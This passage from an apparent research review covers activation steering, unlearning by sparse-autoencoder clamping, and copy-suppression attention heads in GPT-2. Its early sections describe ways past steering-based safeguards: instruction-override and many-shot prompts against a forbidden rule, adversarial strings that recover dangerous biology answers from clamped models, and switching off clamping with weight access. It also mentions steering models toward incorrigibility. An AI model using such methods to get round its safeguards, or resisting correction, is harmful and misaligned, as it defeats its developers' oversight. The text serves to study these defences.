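The vector was already ahead on these rules before the attack, unlike on the 100 concepts, so not all of its lead under attack comes from robustness. But its score also fell less, by 21% on the smaller model and 24% on the larger one, compared with 44% and 64% for a prompt before the question and about 80% on both models for a prompt after it. Wu and colleagues attribute the larger model's weakness to its skill at following instructions, including the instruction to ignore the others.

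The advantage is less consistent on small models. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the prompt placed before the question scored 0.774 under attack. The RePS vector scored 0.808 at layer 10 but only 0.557 at layer 20.

A second attack, on the 12-billion-parameter model, filled the prompt with up to 200 questions and answers that all followed the forbidden rule. The vector again did much better than a prompt placed before the question, but a prompt placed after the question now did about as well as the vector. That prompt's drawback was that the model often repeated the hidden instruction to the user before answering.

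Both attacks target instructions, so it is not surprising that they work better against instructions. An attacker who knew about the vector would instead look for text that activates the concept strongly enough to remain after the subtraction. Against such text, gated removal should do better than subtraction because it removes more when the concept is more strongly activated, but these experiments didn't test this.

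How well the vector worked also depended on the rule. It was good at stopping the model from answering in a particular language or using emojis and exclamation marks, but poor at keeping out the past tense, the passive voice and double line breaks. Wu and colleagues suggest that the features in the first group are unusual in the model's ordinary answers, so the training examples show a clearer contrast. It may also matter that ordinary answers already lack emojis, while avoiding the past tense may require a different construction in every other sentence. The features in the second group are normally present, so the lack of a specified replacement becomes a problem again.

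Suppression can succeed without a chosen substitute, but its effect can be narrow. In one example, a user asked in capital letters for instructions on wrapping a present and told the model to use only capitals. With the vector subtracted, the 12-billion-parameter model gave clear instructions in ordinary type, which nobody had to specify as the alternative. But it still introduced them as a guide "using all capital letters", so the vector had changed how the answer looked but not how the model described it.

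### Words that lie opposite the concept

Subtraction can also promote unrelated words, as when subtracting a publishing concept made "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. The algebra in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper by the AI company Guide Labs about its 8-billion-parameter model Steerling-8B, shows why. Let e be the concept's direction, with length 1, and W(y) the vector for token y in the unembedding matrix. The dot product a(y) = W(y)·e then measures how much the concept promotes the token. Subtracting the concept's contribution with strength s changes the token's logit z(y) to

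z(y) − s·a(y)

If a(y) is negative, the logit goes up. The proposed remedy is to set negative values of a(y) to zero:

z(y) − s·max(0, a(y))

Suppose a model has three candidates for the next word: "journal" with a logit of 2, "garden" with 1 and "problem" with 0. Their values of a(y) are 1, 0 and −1. With a strength of 2, the two formulas give quite different results.

| | Journal | Garden | Problem |
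|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Subtraction | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Gated logit mask | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

Subtraction turns "problem" from the least likely word into the most likely one only because its vector points away from publishing. With the mask, "garden" becomes the most likely word because it was already second, and "problem" gains only its share of the probability that "journal" lost.

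The mask solves the problem of opposite words but loses the advantage of gated removal, which acts only where the concept is present in the activation. The mask lowers the same words by the same amount everywhere, so it would make "journal" less likely both in a conversation about publishing and in one about someone's diary.

Gated removal does not fully solve the problem of opposite words. If the activation has a reading of 1 along the publishing direction just before the unembedding, deleting that component lowers the logit for "journal" by 1 and raises the logit for "problem" by 1, so all three words end up equally likely. This rise is limited, because the publishing concept had been lowering "problem" by 1 and removal only cancels that effect. Subtraction can raise "problem" well past this point, and it raises the word even when the activation contains no trace of publishing.

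Guide Labs combines the mask with a negative injection, which subtracts the concept's direction from the activations in several layers. Since this injection has no gate, it could still promote opposite words. The paper's steering benchmark doesn't test whether this happens, because it measures only amplification.

Two other publications from the company describe suppression in the same model. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) explains how to delete one concept's contribution before it reaches the output. Its example is a question about a landlord who won't return a deposit. The deletion is meant to stop the model from mentioning tenancy law at all, although an answer without it would probably be of little use to the tenant. Nguyen's evaluation of 2,000 generated texts again covers only inserting concepts.

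Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports an intervention that reduced the share of harmful answers from 80% to 29% on prompts that ask for harmful content. Fine-tuning a Llama model on 10,000 corrective examples had a smaller effect. But the intervention combined suppression of harmful concepts with a technique that promotes refusal by copying the pattern of active concepts from the sentence "I cannot help with that". The reported figure therefore doesn't show how much of the reduction came from suppression.

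### Turning features down to remove knowledge

Experiments with sparse autoencoders provide more direct measurements. Researchers turn down the features for a subject and leave the rest unchanged. Clamping a feature means setting it to a fixed value.

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They ran two collections of biology texts through the model, one dangerous and one harmless, and counted how often each of about 16,000 features in layer 7 was active. They discarded features active on more than a tiny share of the harmless text, for example one token in 10,000, and kept those most often active on the dangerous text. Their best configuration used five features. Whenever the activation of one of these features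 rose above a small threshold, the method set its activation to −300.

A variant used ten features as triggers. When any of them was active, it left that feature unchanged and set a different one to −500. An automatic labelling system had associated this other feature with refusal. For comparison, Khoriaty and colleagues also used Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which retrains the model so that dangerous text produces random activations. They measured forgetting with 1,273 questions on dangerous biology, and general knowledge with questions on history, geography, ageing and computer science. All the questions had four options, so guessing gives 25%.

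| | Dangerous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.60% | 57.10% |
| RMU | 31.50% | 58.34% |
| Clamping five features | 29.85% | 55.17% |
| Clamping the refusal feature | 27.18% | 53.52% |

Clamping five features eliminated about 86% of the model's advantage over guessing on the dangerous questions, but lowered its general knowledge score by two percentage points. RMU eliminated slightly less of the advantage without lowering the general knowledge score. These results come from the best configuration of each method, so all of them would probably be somewhat worse on new questions. The comparison may also favour clamping a little on subjects close to biology, because Khoriaty and colleagues used harmless biology texts to choose the features but general encyclopedia text to train RMU.

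In an earlier version of the technique, the gate opened whenever a feature exceeded a threshold of zero. Khoriaty and colleagues found that it opened far too often, because features were seldom exactly zero, even on text where they should have been irrelevant.

Gated removal would set an active feature to zero, while this method sets it to −300. The method is better described as a strong gated subtraction, and its success doesn't show that removal alone would have been enough. Multiple-choice questions also don't show what the model writes once the intervention is triggered. In a small test, Khoriaty and colleagues searched for a string of characters that would make the model give a dangerous answer to one question. The search worked on the original model, while RMU and the refusal variant produced gibberish. Gibberish is safe, but it would have scored zero in AxBench, and it suggests that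 the intervention disrupted the model's output in general rather than just removing one piece of knowledge.

A newer study avoids the extreme values. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, first trained four models on facts about invented authors and then tried to suppress the facts about particular authors. For each author they ranked features by how much more active they were on that author than on the authors to be retained. They selected between 50 and 500 top features and multiplied each by

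exp(−4c)

where c runs from 0 for the lowest-ranked selected feature to 1 for the highest. The highest-ranked feature thus keeps 2% of its activity and the lowest-ranked one keeps all of it. Since these features are never negative, the method can't push them past zero, and it has no effect on a feature that is inactive. This is close to gated removal as its supporters describe it.

Hatua and colleagues measured how much the intervention raised the model's loss (its average error in predicting text) on the forgotten author and on the retained authors, then divided the first rise by the second. A ratio of 1 means the loss rose equally on both. The table gives the averages over all layers for the smallest and largest autoencoders.

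| Features in the autoencoder | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 64,000 | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

In the best case, the loss on retained authors still rose by about a sixth as much as the loss on the forgotten one. Hatua and colleagues attribute the differences to overlap, since suppressing features that respond to both groups of authors harms performance on both. In GPT-2 Large, the overlap among the most relevant features fell from 90% to 47% as the autoencoder grew, whereas in GPT-2 Small it rose to nearly 100%. Llama fits this explanation less well, because its overlap and its ratio both increased between 4,000 and 16,000 features.

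Part of the improved ratio could also come from more accurate reconstruction. The method replaces the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, which is never perfect. This introduces some error on every text, even when the concept is absent and none of the selected features is active. A larger autoencoder usually reduces this error. Comparing the damped model with one that uses the undamped reconstruction would separate the effect of damping from that of reconstruction error.

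Neither method deletes the knowledge from the model's weights. Hatua and colleagues warn that their measurements don't rule out that adversarial prompts could recover it, and Khoriaty and colleagues note that anyone with access to the weights can switch off the clamping.

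## The view that the sign matters less than the starting point, strength and method

Wu and colleagues' vectors did about equally well at promotion and suppression relative to a written prompt. Some researchers would expect this because they regard promotion and suppression as opposite directions along one axis. They attribute most reported differences between the two to how likely the behaviour was before steering, how strong the steering was and which operation the experimenters used.

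The sign often depends only on labelling. A vector built from mean differences reverses when someone swaps the positive and negative examples, so subtracting a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, is the same as adding one for incorrigibility. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) describes an experiment with this swap. Steering shifted the models a lot toward incorrigibility but less toward corrigibility, because they were already highly corrigible. Under the original labels, this result looks like evidence that suppression works better than promotion, but swapping the labels reverses that conclusion.

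### Equal shifts, unequal probabilities

The mathematical case starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions. If that is right, a simple classifier can estimate from an activation h the probability that a concept applies:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is the direction the classifier reads, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function. The log-odds of the concept are w·h + b. Adding a vector v with strength α changes them to

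(w·h + b) + α(w·v)

The last term doesn't depend on h, so the shift is the same for every prompt, and reversing the sign of α reverses the shift. If the model's behaviour follows these log-odds, promotion and suppression with the same size of α change them by equal amounts in opposite directions. The probabilities still change by unequal amounts, as in the breakfast example. The table gives the effect of a shift of 2 in log-odds.

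| Starting probability | After promotion | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 88% | 12% |
| 95% | 99.3% | 72% |

When a behaviour starts at a rate of 5%, promotion adds 23 percentage points but suppression removes only about 4, because the rate can't fall below zero (a floor effect). At a starting rate of 95%, a ceiling effect limits promotion, so suppression makes the larger change. The two changes are equal only when the starting rate is 50%.

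The choice of measure can reverse whether promotion or suppression looks stronger. If a behaviour occurs 5% of the time, log-odds shifts of equal size make it 5.6 times as common under promotion and one-seventh as common under suppression. Suppression therefore looks weaker in percentage points but stronger as a ratio.

Differences between methods are also harder to detect when the rate is near zero. Doubling the suppressive shift from 2 to 4 would lower the rate from 0.7% to 0.1%, and a test with 100 responses would hardly ever detect that.

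*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which models were often easier to steer in one direction along a dimension than in the other. Unequal starting points alone could produce this pattern. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses the starting point to classify character traits, calling a trait natural if the unsteered model already scores at least 70 out of 100 on it and strong steering adds no more than 10 points. A trait that starts at 95 can gain at most 5 points, so a small gain doesn't show that the vector is weak.

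### A test of the log-odds model

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested this reasoning mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They used sets of 1,000 questions that ask whether the model would say a particular statement. For each question, one answer, "Yes" or "No", fits a persona such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They steered toward and away from each persona at 33 strengths between −10 and 10, and also added up to 128 examples of answers that fit the persona to the prompt. They read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" from the logits, so they could detect changes too small to show up in sampled answers.

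Their model adds the effects of steering and examples:

log-odds = s + aα + γN^k

Here s is the starting log-odds, α is the steering strength, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and N is the number of examples. The parameters γ and k describe how evidence from examples accumulates. Bigelow and colleagues estimated s, a, γ and k from the model's average answers. For strengths they had left out of the estimation, the predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas. They found similar correlations on Qwen and Gemma models and on a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

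The formula uses the same a for promotion and suppression, so a good fit supports a single axis. The formula also fitted concepts that the model already favours, such as an interest in science, though less closely (a correlation of 0.87). But the correlation doesn't test symmetry directly, because some of the variation comes from the number of examples. One unit of steering could still have a somewhat different effect at positive and negative strengths. Estimating a separate a for each sign would show whether it does.

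The formula also implies that a user who can add enough examples will overcome any fixed subtraction. Suppose s is −3 (a probability of about 5%), a and γ are 1, and k is 0.5. Without steering, the persona's answer becomes the more likely one after 9 examples. With a strength of 1 it takes 4 examples, and with a strength of −1 it takes 16. Wu and colleagues' vectors succeeded against 200 examples, but that success may not extend to longer prompts.

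The model breaks down outside a limited range of strengths, which was −3 to 3 for three of the personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the two related to nihilism. Beyond that range, the probability of the persona's answer moved toward 50% for both signs, even after many examples. Very strong subtraction would therefore make a behaviour that starts at 5% more common. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini, a small model. Bigelow and colleagues mostly studied concepts with two possible answers, and they modelled averages, which can hide prompts that respond differently from most.

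*Why Steering Works* (2026) describes the same breakdown with a decay term. The log-odds of a preference change almost linearly under weak steering, but once the activations leave their usual range, the response becomes strongly nonlinear and can collapse.

### What happens at high strength

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) explain part of this breakdown by tracking individual words. They studied a simplified model in which every word belongs to exactly one concept and the model has learned its training data perfectly. They proved that steering multiplies the probability p(z) of each word z by an exponential factor and then rescales the results to sum to 1:

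new probability of z ∝ p(z)·exp(αM(z))

M(z) is the average log-probability of the word in texts that express the concept, minus its average in texts that don't. It is positive for words that belong to the concept and negative for all others. The table applies the formula to an invented example with a vector for joy.

| Word | M | α = −6 | α = −2 | No steering | α = 2 | α = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
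| ecstatic | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| happy | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| garden | −1 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| invoice | −2 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At moderate strengths, the two signs have nearly equal and opposite effects. The log-odds of a joyful word rise by about 4.6 at a strength of 2 and fall by about the same amount at −2. At higher strengths, "happy" becomes less likely again because "ecstatic" overtakes it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls as the strength increases. Only the words with the highest M keep becoming more likely.

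Strong subtraction does remove joy, but the model then writes "invoice" almost every time because that word has the lowest M, which is another case of the problem of opposite words. Strong promotion also converges on a single word, but that word belongs to the requested concept.

The cost of weak steering, by contrast, doesn't depend on the sign. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that for small α the model's loss on its training text rises by about

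½Vα²

where V measures how much M varies among the words the model might write next. Because α is squared, a small step in either direction costs the same. At very high strengths the loss levels off. A transformer normalises the residual stream before converting it into logits, so once the steering vector is much larger than everything else in the stream, the output no longer depends on the prompt.

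They tested these predictions on 11 models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to models with 8 billion, and on 12 concepts including joy, evil and mathematics. In all the models, loss followed a U-shaped curve around a steering strength of zero. In most cases, the share of answers expressing the concept followed the predicted S-shaped curve. When they steered strongly away from a concept, none of the most likely words was related to it.

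The S-shaped curve was less reliable in early layers, on Llama 2 and for difficult concepts such as lying. Some of the irregularities came from the language model that judged the answers. For example, it counted gloomy words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil until Taimeskhanov and colleagues gave it more precise instructions. The judge also accepted any related word, even in nonsensical text, so a high score doesn't mean the steered text was usable.

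### Steering toward English is easier

Steering between languages is a harder test of this view. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, steered models between pairs of languages by adding a direction that separates the two. A strength of 1 moves an activation by the average distance between the languages along this direction. Srivastav tried many layers and strengths and counted an output as successful if it scored at least 0.8 for the target language and wasn't too repetitive. The table gives the share of successful outputs.

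| Model and other language | Away from English | Toward English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B, Chinese | 0.288 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Chinese | 0.147 | 0.462 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, Chinese | 0.066 | 0.825 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese | 0.137 | 0.365 |
| Gemma 4 12B, Chinese | 0.209 | 0.345 |
| Granite 4.1 8B, Chinese | 0.111 | 0.464 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, Spanish | 0.232 | 0.447 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Spanish | 0.202 | 0.359 |

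Steering toward English was easier in all eight cases. Neither direction was consistently easier between Chinese and Spanish. These differences don't show whether promotion or suppression works better, because every intervention promotes one language and suppresses the other. But if only the size of the shift mattered, steering from Chinese to English should be as easy as the reverse.

Part of the gap could come from the starting points. Without steering, Qwen 3.5 2B wrote almost no Chinese in response to English prompts, while its answers to Chinese prompts were only 89% Chinese characters. Switching from English to Chinese therefore required a larger change than switching from Chinese to English. The scoring may also contribute, because the English score in the Chinese experiments was the share of characters that weren't Chinese, so text in a third language would have counted as English.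 But the gap also appeared in the Spanish experiments, which were scored with a language classifier.

English also seems to be the models' default. When Srivastav removed the language component in the last layer of Qwen 3.5 2B, the share of Chinese characters in its answers to Chinese prompts fell from 89% to 18%. Some larger Qwen models drifted toward English after random changes of the same size as the steering. The log-odds argument doesn't predict this drift, since a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the language direction and should hardly shift the log-odds. A better explanation is that disturbing the model makes it fall back on English, which helps steering toward English and hinders steering away from it.

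Written instructions showed a similar difference. Asking for Chinese worked in 83% of cases and asking for English in 100%, while steering at a well-chosen setting achieved 90% and 100%, respectively. The difficulty of moving a model away from English therefore affects prompting as well as steering.

Steering away from English can work, since all four larger models in the table switched completely in both directions at some combination of layer and strength. The directions differed in how many combinations worked. This difference matters when someone chooses a setting on one set of prompts and uses it on another, because a narrower range of working settings leaves less room for error.

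Strength could also matter more than sign. Srivastav had Qwen 3.5 2B answer 200 school science questions while steering it toward Chinese. Its accuracy fell from 92% without steering to 80.5% with moderate steering, mostly because some answers no longer had a valid format. With strong steering, it reasoned in Chinese every time but never gave a valid answer.

### A vector can recognise a concept without writing it

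The log-odds argument assumes that the direction used to recognise a concept also controls what the model writes. This assumption fails for mathematical concepts. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics*, Gangloff (2026) built mean-difference vectors for concepts such as groups and metric spaces in two reasoning models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Steering strengths are fractions of the typical activation length, so a strength of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as a typical activation.

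Gangloff measured the effect in two ways. For the internal readout, Gangloff fed the finished text back through the unsteered model and measured how far its activations pointed along the concept vector. For the second measure, a separate language model compared the steered text with an unsteered version and judged which was more about the concept.

Adding the vector raised the readout and subtracting it lowered the readout, but only within a narrow range. On the larger model, the range was about 0.15 to 0.55 for both signs. On the smaller model, subtraction began to work at 0.24 and addition at 0.36.

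The text changed much less. On everyday questions, such as how many seconds there are in a week, adding a vector at a strength of 0.55 moved the readout by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge detected almost no change. The judge was sensitive enough to clearly detect a single sentence about the concept when Gangloff inserted one into unsteered text, even though this moved the readout by only 0.15 standard deviations.

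Steering had a visible effect only where the concept was already relevant. For instance, a text about abelian groups, a special kind of group, may well mention groups in general. On such texts, the smaller model named the broader concept 0.51 times per 100 words without steering.

| Strength | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.33 |

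Addition had the larger relative effect at the lower strength, and subtraction did at the higher strength. The judge detected only the subtraction, with a score of −0.18 at a strength of 0.36. Random directions scored −0.11, so this is weak evidence that suppression works better. On these texts, the judge also responded mainly to names and missed inserted sentences that described the broader concept without naming it.

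To find out why the text changed so little, Gangloff compared each concept vector with the direction that most increases the probability of the concept's name. For mathematical concepts, the two were almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.01 to 0.02. A concept vector would therefore need to be 50 to 100 times stronger than the name's direction to change the name's probability by the same amount, and the text becomes incoherent at much lower strengths. For emotions, the average similarity was 0.06 to 0.09.

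These vectors shift the log-odds of the name very little in either direction. Weak suppression may therefore mean only that the vector has little control over the output, and testing promotion with the same vector would help show this.

At strengths above the window, the sign no longer determined even the direction in which the readout moved. At a strength of 1.3, subtracting the vector raised the readout by at least 28 standard deviations. The readouts of many other concepts rose too, and the text Gangloff inspected was incoherent, so the rise came from damage to the model rather than a real increase in the concept.

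### Side effects, coherence and the choice of method

Many side effects also reverse with the sign. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering toward sycophancy made attacks on a model's safety training more successful, while steering toward some other behaviours made them less successful. Reversing the vectors approximately reversed these effects. Yang and colleagues found that adding some vectors at low strength slightly improved a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model's score on a general knowledge test, while subtracting them removed the gain or made the score worse. In both studies, which sign did less harm depended on the concept.

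Coherence is harder to reconcile with a single axis. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that strengthening a character trait in Qwen 2.5 7B made its text incoherent at lower strengths than suppressing the trait did, and the decline was steeper. Floor effects on the trait can't explain this, because coherence was rated separately. The likely reason is that promotion pushed the model toward extreme personas it rarely adopts, while suppression moved it toward the neutral text it often writes. If so, promoting an ordinary trait should do less damage than suppressing one. Perplexity didn't show quite the same difference between the signs, so part of the coherence gap may come from how the judge rates strange personas.

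The choice of operation can also make a difference. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) distinguishes adding a fixed vector from amplification, which multiplies the part of the activation that already lies along the direction. Amplification can't introduce an absent concept, so it is a closer counterpart to projection removal than addition is.

Gangloff's results show how much the operation can matter. Setting the reading along a concept vector to zero lowered the readout and damaged the text less than subtraction did. Setting it to between 1 and 1.5 times the concept's usual level did not raise the readout, and at twice that level and above, the text got worse. This operation therefore only lowered the readout, whereas adding or subtracting a fixed vector had moved it both ways. The judge detected no change specific to the concept with any of these variations, so the advantage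 for suppression was limited to the readout.

The view therefore explains percentage-point differences well when a behaviour starts out rare or common, as well as side effects that reverse with the sign. Neither the log-odds argument nor floor effects explain the pull toward English or the greater loss of coherence under promotion. The pull toward English would be the same whether one described the intervention as promoting English or suppressing Chinese. The coherence gap does depend on the sign, but perhaps only because researchers tend to name their vectors after unusual behaviours, so promoting those behaviours moves the output away from ordinary text.

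## How an attention head suppresses repeated words

Geva and colleagues' evidence that models predict by promotion came only from feed-forward blocks. Attention heads can also lower words' logits. The best-understood example is L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting both from 0) in GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that this head's main effect is to lower a word's logit when the model is about to repeat it, which they call copy suppression. Ordinary training produced this head, so promotion can't fully explain how models choose words.

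### Heads that write against the right answer

L10H7 first attracted interest because it seemed to make the model worse. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences in which one of two people gives the other something. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average gap between the two logits was 3.56.

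To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution to the output, one head at a time, with its contribution for a matching sentence with three unrelated names. The gap shrank a lot for three heads, called Name Mover Heads, which attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The gap grew for L10H7 and L11H10, so in the intact model both heads pushed the output away from the right answer. Wang and colleagues called these two Negative Name Mover Heads.

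The negative heads do nearly the opposite of what the Name Movers do. When Wang and colleagues passed single names through a Name Mover's weights, the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they repeated the test on the negative heads with the sign of the weights reversed, the figure was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

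Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads help the model hedge, because training penalises confident mistakes heavily. Raising a word's probability from 90% to 99% lowers the loss by only about 0.1 if that word is correct. If another word held the remaining 10% and turns out to be correct, its fall to 1% raises the loss by 2.3. A head that reduces the model's confidence could therefore lower the average loss, even if it does harm on an easy task like this one.

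The model also uses a different kind of inhibition on these sentences. Four S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject, here "John") write information about the repeated name into the residual stream, mainly about where it first appeared. This makes the Name Movers attend to "John" less and so copy it less, whereas L10H7 lowers the logit of a name that other heads have already copied.

### From "love" to "war"

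McDougall and colleagues examined what L10H7 does in ordinary text. Their main example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war".

1. Earlier layers predict "love", a word that is already in the text.
2. At the word "and", L10H7 attends back to "love".
3. L10H7 adds a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit for "love", so that "war" can win.

The same steps explain the puzzling result on names. The Name Movers predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the sentence, so L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, even though the repeated name is the right answer on this task. The suppression is too weak to change the model's top choice, so the model still does well.

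To find out how often this happens in ordinary text, McDougall and colleagues replaced the head's output with its average and looked at the 5% of predictions where this did the most damage. These predictions account for half of the head's benefit to the model. In 80% of the ones they sampled, a single word from earlier in the text met three conditions:

- it was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before L10H7
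- it was among the two tokens that the head attended to most
- it was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most

The logit lens reveals the model's intermediate predictions by applying the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the network. In one sentence about Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess passwords, the model was about to write "Adobe" again, and the head made "passwords" more likely.

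The head also suppresses variants of the repeated word. When a text had mentioned "prisons", for example, the head suppressed "prison". In 42% of cases, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of these cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of the attended one, with a different ending, capitalisation or spacing.

### Evidence from the weights

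Because tests on text cover only the words that appear in it, McDougall and colleagues also used the head's weights to check every token in the vocabulary. An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what it writes, so the researchers tested each set separately.

For attention, they calculated a score for every pair of tokens:

score(i, j) = uᵢ·A·eⱼ

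Here uᵢ is the unembedding vector of a token i that the model is predicting, and eⱼ represents a token j that appeared earlier in the text. The matrix A comes from the head's attention weights. The scores form a grid with a row for each predicted token and a column for each earlier token, so each diagonal entry pairs a token with itself. If the head attends to words that the model is about to repeat, the diagonal entry should be the largest in its row. This was true for 95.72% of the vocabulary.

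The head seems to respond specifically to the model's predictions. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them, so the head could simply be matching any token with itself. To test this, McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation, replacing the vector for the token the model is predicting with the vector for a token it is reading. The diagonal stood out much less than in the original calculation.

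For the output, they calculated how attending to token j changes the logit of every token k:

change(k, j) = uₖ·B·eⱼ

The matrix B comes from the weights that determine what the head writes. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten tokens whose logits fell most. On real text, this was true in 78.24% of cases where a token received more than 10% of the head's attention. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "the" and "that". These words are so common that seeing one gives little reason to expect it again, so the model may rarely copy them, which would leave the head little to suppress.

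The 95.72% is weaker evidence about attention than it appears, because the calculation assumes that the residual stream contains only a single predicted token. When McDougall and colleagues ran the model on real text but kept only the part of the stream that pointed toward the predicted word, the head often attended to the repeated word much less. So other information in the stream also affects where the head attends. The researchers couldn't identify this information, although on the name task it comes from the same Name Mover Heads that make the prediction.

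### How much of the head this explains

McDougall and colleagues then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect remained. They let the head use information only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and each of these tokens could only lower its own logit. In the example, the head still lowers the logit for "love", but nearly everything else it does is replaced with an average.

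To measure the result, they used the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

share preserved = 1 − D(restricted)/D(removed)

D(restricted) is the average divergence from the normal model's predictions when the head can only suppress copying, and D(removed) is the average divergence when the head's direct effect is replaced by an average. Copy suppression's share of the head's effect is 1 − D(restricted)/D(removed), so divergences of 0.023 and 0.100 would give 77%. The measured share was 76.9%, and it rose to 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where the head mattered most.

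The result depends on what exactly one restricts and measures.

| Version of the test | Share preserved |
|---|---|
| Restrict the output only | 81.1% |
| Restrict the attended tokens only | 95.2% |
| Restrict both | 76.9% |
| Restrict both, measured by net change in loss | 82% |
| Restrict both, measured by absolute change in loss | 45% |
| Recalculate attention from the predicted words alone | 25% |
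| The same, with related words and fitted adjustments | 61% |

The 76.9% figure is weak evidence of when the head attends to a word or how strongly, because the restricted head keeps its normal attention to the tokens that pass the filter. The experiments in the last two rows test this by recalculating the attention from the model's predictions, and they preserve much less. Many of the failures involved capitalised words, which the head suppressed even though the recalculation gave them little attention. McDougall and colleagues think the head was still performing copy suppression in these cases and their method failed to detect it.

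Many other heads in the last three layers also scored above 50% on this kind of test, though none scored as high as L10H7, so its 76.9% should not be judged against a baseline of zero.

The gap between 82% and 45% has a different cause. L10H7 makes almost as many predictions worse as it makes better, and these changes largely cancel out in the net figure. The absolute figure counts every change, so it also includes the many small effects that copy suppression doesn't explain.

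Overall, the head helps the model slightly. Removing its direct effect raised the model's average loss of about 3 by 0.01. The head also shifts the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Most of the other heads make the model more confident, so L10H7 partly corrects for them.

### Copy suppression in other models

Other researchers had already found "anti-induction" heads in larger models. If a random sequence contains A followed by B and A then appears again, most models learn to predict B. Anti-induction heads lower the logit for B. In the published version of *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) suspected that this was the same mechanism as copy suppression, since B is also a word the model is about to repeat. They scored heads from several model families on random sequences and on the name task, and the two scores were strongly correlated among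 heads that suppressed the expected answer on both. L10H7 scored high on both, although the tasks have little in common apart from repetition.

The largest model in that comparison had about 6 billion parameters. In Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, McDougall and colleagues still found heads that suppress copying in ordinary text, but each head had a weaker effect. They suggest that larger models spread the suppression over more heads. On the name task, the Llama models had no clear division between heads that promote the right name and heads that suppress it, so the detailed account of GPT-2 Small probably doesn't apply to them.

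### Copying comes first in training

McDougall and colleagues did not know why negative heads form but proposed three explanations. The heads might reduce overconfidence in general, correct for earlier heads that copy too readily, or stop the model from repeating the current token. A model may be prone to repeating the current token if it uses one matrix for both reading and predicting. Negative heads also appear in models with separate matrices, so a shared matrix can't be the only reason they form. They suggested checking saved copies of a model from different points in training to see whether negative heads appear along with copying.

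Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did something similar with Pythia, a family of models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. They used the name task and counted how often the model gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John". Guessing would give 50%. The three models they studied most closely all started near 50%, fell well below it, and then rose to nearly 100%.

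For each model, they found the head that, at the end of training, contributed most to the right answer by suppressing the repeated name. They then traced that head back through earlier copies of the model. The table shows the head's attention to the second "John" and how far its output pointed toward "John", where a negative number means suppression.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step with the lowest accuracy | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
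| Accuracy at that step | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
| Attention at that step | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Attention at step 3,000 | 0.85 | 0.72 | not measured |
| Attention at the end | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Output at that step | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
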